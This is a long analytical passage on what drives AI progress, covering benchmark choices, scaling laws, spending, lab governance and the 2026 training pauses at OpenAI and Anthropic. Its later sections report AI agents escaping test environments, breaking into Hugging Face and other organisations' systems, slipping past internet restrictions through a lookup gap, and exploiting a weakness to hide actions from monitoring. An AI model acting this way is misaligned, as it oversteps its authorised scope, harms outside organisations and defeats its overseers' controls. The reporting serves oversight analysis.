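|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

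Managers earn roughly a seventh of all American wages, but their work receives only about a tenth of the attention in AI benchmarks that their pay would predict. The benchmarks also concentrate on finding information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does. Researchers prefer tasks they can state in a few lines and check automatically. Such tasks have a low K in the earlier formula, so the skew toward them would be rational for a company seeking revenue as well as for an academic who wants to publish.

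The study is weaker evidence about developers than it first appears. Universities built many of the benchmarks, and developers' private training data may have a different mix. The comparison also counts each task equally, regardless of size. ColBench, a collection of mostly simple synthetic tasks, contributes 860 tasks, while the Remote Labor Index contributes nine, one of which might take a professional a week.

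People who set up agents for their own use choose a somewhat broader range of work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) uses configurations published on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure how closely agents' skills match each occupation's tasks. Programmers score highest, at 0.191, but management analysts score nearly as high, at 0.185, and technical writers score 0.172. This suggests unmet demand for agents in business analysis, even among people who mostly write software.

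Benchmark designers could also choose tasks without regard to wages. *JobBench* (2026) criticises GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for "telling a replacement story" because they select work by its economic value, and instead considers which tasks people want to hand over. OpenAI has moved part of the way in this direction with a new test of everyday tasks, described by Head Topics, that covers unpaid work such as meal planning and apartment hunting. OpenAI started with surveys of how people spend their time, then asked roughly 4,000 people what they wanted help with. When ChatGPT plans a family's meals, no employer saves on wages, though the family might pay for a subscription.

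Training aimed at a few kinds of work can improve a system at many others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. It finds that AI mostly improves gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. A developer that focuses on programming can therefore also end up with a model that is better at paralegal work, which limits how much anyone can infer about the developer's intentions from what its models do well.

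### A narrower field of research

Concern that companies were narrowing AI research predates the current agents. For *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos used a statistical model to sort 110,000 AI papers by topic and measured how evenly research was spread across topics. Diversity had stagnated and, on some measures, declined. Papers with authors from private companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers, mainly because a few large technology companies published heavily on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. These companies did relatively little work on other methods, health or AI's social effects.

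Klinger and colleagues interpret this narrowing through economic models of innovation races. When discoveries build on each other, firms hurry towards whatever pays soonest, and too few researchers work on alternatives with larger but later benefits. An early lead can then become permanent, because engineers, tools and suppliers all specialise in the dominant method. The mechanism they propose therefore depends on expected customers as well as on the choices of the few companies that narrowed the field.

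Later research found a similar narrowing in tests. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues showed that researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, many of them from a few elite institutions. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that agent benchmarks have the same problem. Klinger and colleagues worried about the field's narrow focus on deep learning, but deep learning has since produced models with an unusually wide range of uses. Nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

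### Research automation as a company goal

Anthropic's prospectus contains the clearest statement of an aim that one would not predict from the wage bill. According to thezvi, the company's core plan is "closing the loop", which means automating research. Anthropic also claims that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It announced in September that it had reached an intermediate goal, a "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and the news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks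 of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

The companies made these measurements themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so a model that overestimated Claude's contribution would inflate the index. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason for caution about AI raters. Its testers tried an AI judge that ranked the models correctly but reported a success rate for GPT-5.5 nearly three times as high as the human judges did. Anthropic's index also depends on where the company draws the line between helping and leading. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August.

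A developer that chose what to train its systems to do by wages alone would give AI research low priority. But Anthropic's prospectus gives a commercial reason for training systems to do AI research, which is to keep rivals from taking its market. The goal is therefore compatible with either explanation of AI development, demand for automated work or concentrated investment.

### Coding fits both accounts

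Coding is the hardest evidence to interpret because it serves both paying customers and research automation. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that when GDPval came out, software development was among the jobs where the top models usually beat the human experts. It suggests that this reflects developers' "focus on automating their own jobs". Programmers' high wages and the ease of checking code would also explain it.

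The type of code that developers train their systems to write could help show what motivates them. Businesses pay large numbers of people to maintain payroll systems, websites and old banking software. Few people write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run AI models efficiently, but AI developers depend on them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, regards a benchmark for writing GPU kernels as a meaningful signal of how well AI systems can build themselves. If all the world's kernel writers earned $2 billion a year and AI took over half of their work, a supplier that kept 20 per cent of the savings would earn only $200 million. A developer that spent billions on this skill would need a reason other than those wages. That reason would not have to be building better AI systems, because better kernels also make it cheaper to serve customers.

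What developers train their systems to do after coding should be more revealing. If they choose tasks by the wages paid for them, they should turn to accounting, sales and management, and pay to build checkers for work that is hard to grade. If they want to automate research, they should train systems to choose experiments, interpret failed training runs and design chips. OpenAI's legal model and its training on professional templates fit the first pattern, while its deadline for an automated researcher fits the second. Since the companies are doing both, it matters how they divide training between office work and research skills, which they do not publish.

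The best test would be a case where the two goals conflict. Suppose a developer built a system that could double the speed of AI research and that many outside firms would pay for. A developer that mainly wanted revenue from customers would tend to sell it widely, unless rivals could use it to catch up, while one that mainly wanted to reach AGI first would keep it. Anthropic already makes a similar choice when it keeps compute for research instead of selling it to customers. But a company may hold back a product today to sell a better one later, so it would have to keep doing this for years, with no sign of the promised revenue, before its choice clearly favoured the sponsor account.

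### How far to trust stated aims

Companies describe their aims differently to different audiences. A prospectus deserves more trust than an interview, because investors can sue over false statements of fact. But the same law gives companies a reason to list every risk they can imagine, and a warning that Anthropic could lose to faster rivals helps protect it from lawsuits if it does. Investors may also pay more for shares in a company that promises to speed up its own progress. On the other hand, thezvi observes that the prospectus is written to make Anthropic sound like an ordinary business and mentions extinction risk only briefly. A plan for AI to build its own successors does not make Anthropic sound ordinary, so the company is a little more likely to mean it.

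Tests are similarly useful for publicity. OpenAI benefits from appearing to measure useful work, and Newsroom America relays the company's December 2026 claim that improvements in benchmark scores coincide with faster growth in business use. But OpenAI published GDPval even though a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had the best score. This makes the results more credible and suggests the company wanted to know how its models performed on paid work.

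Spending is better evidence than either. OpenAI and Anthropic pay to train their models on office tasks, and they also devote scarce compute to research. I think developers pursue both goals, and see automating customers' work and automating research as stages of the same business. When the goals conflict, the people in charge have considerable freedom to choose between them. Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, even if the company issues more shares. Other shareholders who wanted less research and more office software could not outvote them on such matters.

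## How far capability depends on spending

Spending by customers or sponsors explains AI progress only if it produces more capable models. If progress came mostly from ideas that cost little to develop, it could continue after both groups cut their spending, and neither demand for automated work nor concentrated investment would explain much of it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's performance to the compute, data and parameters that went into it. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is high when the model predicts the next piece of a text badly. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest falls as training compute rises:

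L = L₀ + k × C^(−γ)

Here L₀ is the unavoidable loss, C is training compute, and k and γ are constants estimated from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a γ of 0.093. At that value, ten times as much compute removes only about 19 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much. An earlier DeepMind study, using different data, found a γ of 0.154, at which 90 times as much compute would halve the avoidable loss.

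Customers don't pay for low loss, however, so the link to useful work needs separate evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same methods at every size. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the families.

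This is reasonable evidence that more compute improves practical ability, though it comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. It also shows why progress is expensive. Each time a developer wants the same proportional improvement, it must multiply its compute by the same factor.

### Spending, chips and efficiency

Developers can also get more from each dollar by using better chips or better methods. Effective compute combines all three:

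effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach the same performance, algorithmic efficiency triples. Because the three factors multiply, we can add their logarithms and calculate how much of the growth each one contributes.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which the organisation updated in November, the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year. For algorithmic efficiency, a common estimate is threefold a year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches the same figure by another route, using the falling price of running open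 models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Spending's share of the growth is then

ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 + ln 3) = 1.253 / 2.750 ≈ 46%

Effective compute grows nearly 16-fold a year on these figures, and slightly less than half of that growth, in logarithms, comes from spending more.

The estimate of spending growth is fairly solid. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gave an older estimate of 2.6-fold a year, based on cloud rental prices, which would lower the share to 39 per cent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so 3.5-fold growth is still plausible for the leading developers.

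Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has since raised his best guess to a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and that his earlier statistical model wrongly assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The estimates also mostly miss improvements from the later stages of training, where developers have recently made some of their largest gains. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, spending's share falls to 32 per cent.

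MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold each year. Developers that are catching up can learn from the leaders, so this does not mean that the leaders could advance as quickly without more compute.

Some of the growth in training compute has also come from longer training runs, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI has estimated that runs became about 1.5 times as long each year, accounting for roughly a third of the growth. After four more years of this, a run that took three months would take about 16, and rivals would probably overtake the model before it was finished. To keep training compute growing at the same rate, developers will have to run more chips at once. They may pay for the same number of chip-hours as they would with longer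 runs, but somebody has to buy the additional chips in advance.

### Efficiency gains that need scale

The decomposition assumes that better methods help equally at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by starting with a small modern language model and removing improvements introduced over the years. Multiplying the separate gains implied that training should be about 22 times as efficient as training an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but the actual gain was only about eightfold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

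Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers, the newer design, at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to the compute that leading developers used in 2023, the total gain was about 3,360-fold:

- The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed 352-fold.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data contributed 3.7-fold.
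- All the other improvements they counted contributed 2.6-fold.

The first two depend on scale and make up 88 per cent of the gain, measured in logarithms. A developer with little compute would have benefited far less from the same inventions.

Suppose a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute. Its algorithmic efficiency keeps rising relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but it does not rise relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that earlier studies may therefore have mistaken the transformer's growing advantage for a series of new inventions.

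The table recalculates spending's share, assuming that 88 per cent of efficiency growth happens only because compute grows. I divided that 88 per cent between spending and better chips in proportion to their contributions to compute.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Spending's share if efficiency is independent of scale | Spending's share if 88% of efficiency growth needs scale |
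|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 53% | 73% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues; *The Price of Progress* | 46% | 72% |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 32% | 71% |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 23% | 69% |

If most efficiency gains need scale, spending accounts for about 70 per cent of progress, almost regardless of which efficiency estimate is right. But the last column attributes to compute alone the gains that needed both compute and an invention. More chips would have achieved much less if nobody had invented the transformer. The higher share is therefore a poor measure of what caused past progress. It is more useful for estimating what would happen if spending stopped growing now, because the inventions already exist.

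The 88 per cent figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained very small models, and Ho points out that they extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Ho and colleagues fitted their statistical model to published language models, they found little sign that new methods had changed the scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also cover innovations only up to 2023 and leave out reasoning models.

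Better data may explain much of what the experiments leave unexplained, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate some of it with other models. In an early example of distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, researchers kept 97 per cent of a model's ability while using 3 per cent of the original training compute. Ho thinks data quality is the better explanation for recent progress, because capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. If so, progress depends less on the size of the largest training run than the last column suggests.

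### Ideas also cost money

Treating spending and ideas as separate factors also understates the role of money, because developers pay for ideas. They pay researchers and run experiments, most of which never lead directly to a product. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs. Data costs money as well. Millidge puts the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, mostly from AI developers.

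AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers how much slower progress would have been with half the funding, compute or researchers. This is hard to answer from experience because all three grew together, so nobody has seen the effect of halving just one. A formal model has the same problem, but at least its assumptions are explicit.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as

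Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. Under this formula, half the computing power would reduce output by 13 per cent, while half the researchers would reduce it by 43 per cent. Halving both would halve output. The model fits several decades of papers, patents and benchmark results reasonably well, including the AI winters.

However, Douglas and Verstyuk based the weights on pay's share of costs at American research organisations, where people are the main expense. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for research computing were about 55 per cent of its research budget in 2025. If computing had a weight of 0.55, halving the amount of computing would reduce output by about 32 per cent. Frontier developers therefore probably depend on computing much more than the field did historically.

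The longer history also shows that AI can improve on small budgets. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* reports that corporate investment in 2021 was about 30 times its 2013 level, and AI had been improving for decades before that. But Douglas and Verstyuk find that the growth in computing power over those decades came almost entirely from falling prices. AI researchers could buy more computing power each year without a larger budget, largely because other customers had paid for better chips.

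### What would happen if spending slowed

If spending on training stayed at its present level while chips and methods continued to improve, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of nearly 16-fold, based on the threefold estimate of algorithmic efficiency. Progress that now takes a year would then take about 22 months. If 88 per cent of the efficiency gains need scale, effective compute would grow only about 2.1-fold a year, and the same progress would take more than three and a half years.

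Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of a model's time horizon is then

e × (1 + λ/β) × g

where g is the growth rate of research compute, e is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 per cent more effective compute, and λ/β is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1 per cent more experimental compute. Since e and λ/β are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

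They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, under which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown would delay AI that can complete month-long tasks half of the time from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can complete them 80 per cent of the time by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

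These dates are illustrative. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems might do enough research to make up for slower growth in compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, and the main result still holds if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027. He has argued that developers have used up an unusually cheap source of progress, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Reinforcement learning began as such a small part of the training budget that developers could increase spending on it about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by about a million. This is a strong reason to think developers can't repeat that gain,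 though they may find another neglected method that is still cheap.

Even without such a change, the present growth of spending will be hard to sustain. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* makes this point about all inputs that grow exponentially. At the current rate, a developer whose largest training run cost $1 billion this year would have to spend $150 billion on one four years from now.

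Revenue could help pay for this. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models earn more revenue, which developers spend on compute to make the next models more capable. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises a company's revenue by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more compute raises capability by 0.3 per cent. Each 1 per cent gain then funds a further gain of 0.6 per cent. Because each further gain is smaller than the one before, revenue adds to progress but could not make it accelerate by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue as an anchor for its forecasts, which makes sense if this loop is important. But revenue can also rise because more people adopt existing models, and developers can spend far more than they earn as long as investors let them.

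The other loop runs through research automation and does not depend on customers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could accelerate without more spending or staff if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and it appears to be rising. If they are right, developers still need growing budgets to keep up the present pace. Above the 15 per cent threshold, a fall in investment would matter less, although a developer would still have to pay for the chips it was already using.

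### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 investors suddenly doubted that capability required so much spending. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion.

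The large technology companies did not cut their spending plans. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon announced they would spend considerably more on long-lived assets in 2025 than in 2024, and American developers kept releasing new models. Ho considers DeepSeek's success less mysterious if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if the company trained partly on other models' output. Matching a level of capability a few months late should then cost much less than reaching it first.

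Both accounts can explain why spending continued. Cheaper AI could attract enough new use to justify more data centres, while a sponsor that feared a Chinese rival would have had a new reason to spend. Because the shock lowered the expected price of AI, brought in a competitor and made investors more doubtful about chipmakers all at once, it doesn't show how developers respond when only their financing changes.

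### The share-price falls of late 2026

The second shock was larger and lasted longer. American technology shares began to fall soon after a record high on 6 October 2026. At the end of the month, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). On 5 November, two days after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports fears that the new Congress would hold up construction. UBS analysts thought pauses could put about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk.

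By 25 November the index had briefly fallen 20 per cent below its record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the fall partly to the election, new tariffs and inflation, and partly to growing concern about debt. The yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to almost 18 per cent.

Borrowing at that rate would make compute more expensive. In the earlier example, the owner of a $10 billion data centre that lasts five years had to charge $2.6 billion a year in rent to earn 10 per cent. To earn 18 per cent, the owner would have to charge $3.2 billion. A developer with a fixed budget could then rent about 18 per cent less computing power, which would set it back by about two months at the present growth rate of spending. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to finance new data centres at any interest rate.

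Spending plans had not fallen by the end of October. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled further investment even as their shares fell. The four largest spenders expected capital expenditure to rise again in the fourth quarter, to $232 billion. But they gave this forecast before the steepest falls in share prices, so we don't yet know whether those falls changed their plans.

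Releases continued too. By 17 November, Epoch AI was testing two new frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases are very weak evidence of the effect of the falls, because the chips that trained the models had been ordered and paid for long before. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build. If lenders stopped financing new ones in November 2026, the resulting shortage might not affect frontier models until 2028. OpenAI's safety pauses make the timing of its releases even harder to interpret.

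Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that shares in the server makers Dell and HPE fell sharply in late November, even though both had just raised their revenue forecasts. Investors had become less willing to pay for AI companies, but demand did not appear to have fallen, since customers were still ordering equipment. However, many of those customers are building data centres with borrowed money, so strong server orders may reflect earlier confidence among lenders more than demand from employers.

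Anthropic's share sale succeeded during the wider fall, but CNA reports that the shares traded 11 per cent below the sale price less than a week after their debut. The company had already received the money, so the drop in price did not reduce what it could spend, though it could make the next sale harder.

To separate the effects of demand and finance, we would need a shock that made borrowing harder for some developers while their customers' orders stayed the same. The debt crisis at companies like CoreWeave may eventually provide one. CoreWeave depends on lenders, while Microsoft could still pay for its data centres from its own cash flow in the third quarter. Suppose CoreWeave's tenants still want capacity in 2027 but the company can't build it, and models that rely on CoreWeave fall behind those that run on Microsoft's chips. The likely cause would then be finance, whereas it would be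 demand if both companies cut back because tenants cancelled.

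## Who could slow or stop development in 2026

A fall in investment might take two years to affect frontier models, but a developer's leaders can stop a training run the day they decide to. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026. Company documents show who can make such decisions and who could overrule them.

### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders own only about a tenth of the company, according to The Paypers (2026). They also hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of ordinary votes but no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They hold it through a company called Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Any four founders, who together own only about 6 per cent of Anthropic, can therefore decide how to use the share's votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder's ordinary shares carry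 another 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61 per cent.

Shareholders vote on directors and proposals, not on training runs, so the founders' votes mainly protect them from investors who want a different policy. The founders have more direct control through their jobs. Dario Amodei is chief executive, Tom Brown is chief compute officer, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Google and Amazon have invested heavily, but they hold Class N shares, which have no votes on ordinary matters.

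The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. If the trustees wanted to stop a training run that management supported, they could replace directors until the board was willing to order a halt or dismiss the chief executive.

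thezvi reports that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters with Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The trust would therefore need some staff support in a serious dispute with the founders. It would also need time to replace directors, and a training run might finish before then.

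*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary written before the prospectus appeared, considers who or what could delay Anthropic's next training run. Its five candidates are the company's own scaling policy, its customers, the partners that finance its computing power, public shareholders and the trust. It argues that the first four have lost this power or never had it. That seems right about public shareholders, because the founders can always outvote them. The commentary may underrate the partners, because a supplier could delay a run by withholding chips, though it would lose rent and probably break a contract.

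Anthropic defends the founders' control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* also quotes a warning in the prospectus that the company may make decisions that "conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The argument for concentrated control is that shareholders cannot force the founders to train or release a model the founders consider dangerous, even if it would be profitable.

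However, the same votes would let founders continue when shareholders wanted to stop. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School objects that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. An investor who agrees can sell the shares but can't vote to slow the company down. So concentrated control reduces risk only if the founders judge the danger better than the shareholders they can outvote.

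thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If one group came up for election each year, replacing a majority of directors through ordinary elections would require winning two years in a row.

### Votes at the other developers

OpenAI also separates ownership from control. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. New investment has since diluted both stakes. The foundation appoints and can replace the company's directors, so Microsoft cannot use its shares to start or stop a training run. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release.

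OpenAI's history shows how weak such formal powers can be. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him but couldn't keep the company's staff without him. Anthropic's trust might face the same difficulty, since the company's founders are just as closely involved in the research.

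At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each, while most other shares carry one. A founder who owns a fraction x of a company on these terms has

10x / (1 + 9x)

of the votes. Zuckerberg owned about 13.5 per cent of Meta in 2025, which gave him about 61 per cent. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Alphabet through a similar arrangement, although neither is chief executive. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's own share sale in 2026 concentrated power with him, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven people.

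At four of these five companies, between one and seven founders can outvote everyone else. At OpenAI, the foundation's directors hold the legal power, but management appears to have made the decisions in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

| Decision | What stopped | What could continue | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks for the models intended for release; until 28 August for the largest run |
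| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and training in higher-risk environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Apparently, service to customers | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

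The first pause came after OpenAI agents left a test environment on their own initiative in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

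Altman announced the August pause as the company's own decision, and the reports mention no vote by directors or shareholders. In The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, he says the whole field will have to coordinate on safety standards but OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, told reporters OpenAI would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

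OpenAI's two-week halt was already over when the company announced it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* dates its restart to 28 August. Although The Straits Times describes this run as the one that would produce Astra, it was more likely for a later version, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after the restart.

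The new safeguards also used extra computing power, because monitoring added about 20 per cent to the amount needed for whatever inference OpenAI monitored. If a developer had a fixed amount of compute for such work and monitored all of it, it would do about 17 per cent less useful work. That reduction continues after a pause ends, so over a year it could slow research more than a two-week halt.

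In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its own models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. This was again a company's decision about its own work, and it was narrower than a halt to all training.

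The incident behind OpenAI's September pause was smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but the response was wider. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post and was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. The agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach outside. It used this gap to send a public chatbot a test question about the capital of France, received the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions, most of them about its assignment.

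OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as intended, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Stopping a run in time therefore requires somebody to recognise that it should stop, as well as the power to stop it at once.

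OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI itself cited the internet gap, and made restarting conditional on a confirmed repair and further security tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, instead links the pause to the company's disclosure, hours earlier, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer.

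The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause ended on 1 October, when training restarted, though OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident on 20 September. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and announced it on 25 September, so the wider pause lasted between 6 and 11 days. The company's statement about the restart refers to "internal inference", which suggests that customers could use released models throughout.

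Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October. Outsiders could inspect some of the safeguards, but OpenAI decided for itself when they were good enough.

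OpenAI also gave up two models, at least for a time. It promised never to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, even though the training process had correctly penalised that behaviour. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions cost more than a short delay because OpenAI had already paid for much of the training, but customers did not have to wait long for a replacement.

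The pauses show that managers could stop expensive work quickly without asking customers or investors for permission. They are weaker evidence that fear of rivals kept the pauses short, because OpenAI linked both restarts to stronger security, and a company with no competitors might also have resumed once it had fixed the flaws. The proposals for a longer, joint slowdown are more useful evidence about the influence of rivals.

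### Attempts at joint restraint

After the July break-ins, more than 1,000 employees of technology companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter urging the US government to back a joint slowdown of work on frontier models. The signatories had some influence themselves, as OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023, but they asked the government to act, presumably because slowing one company would not slow its rivals.

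Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

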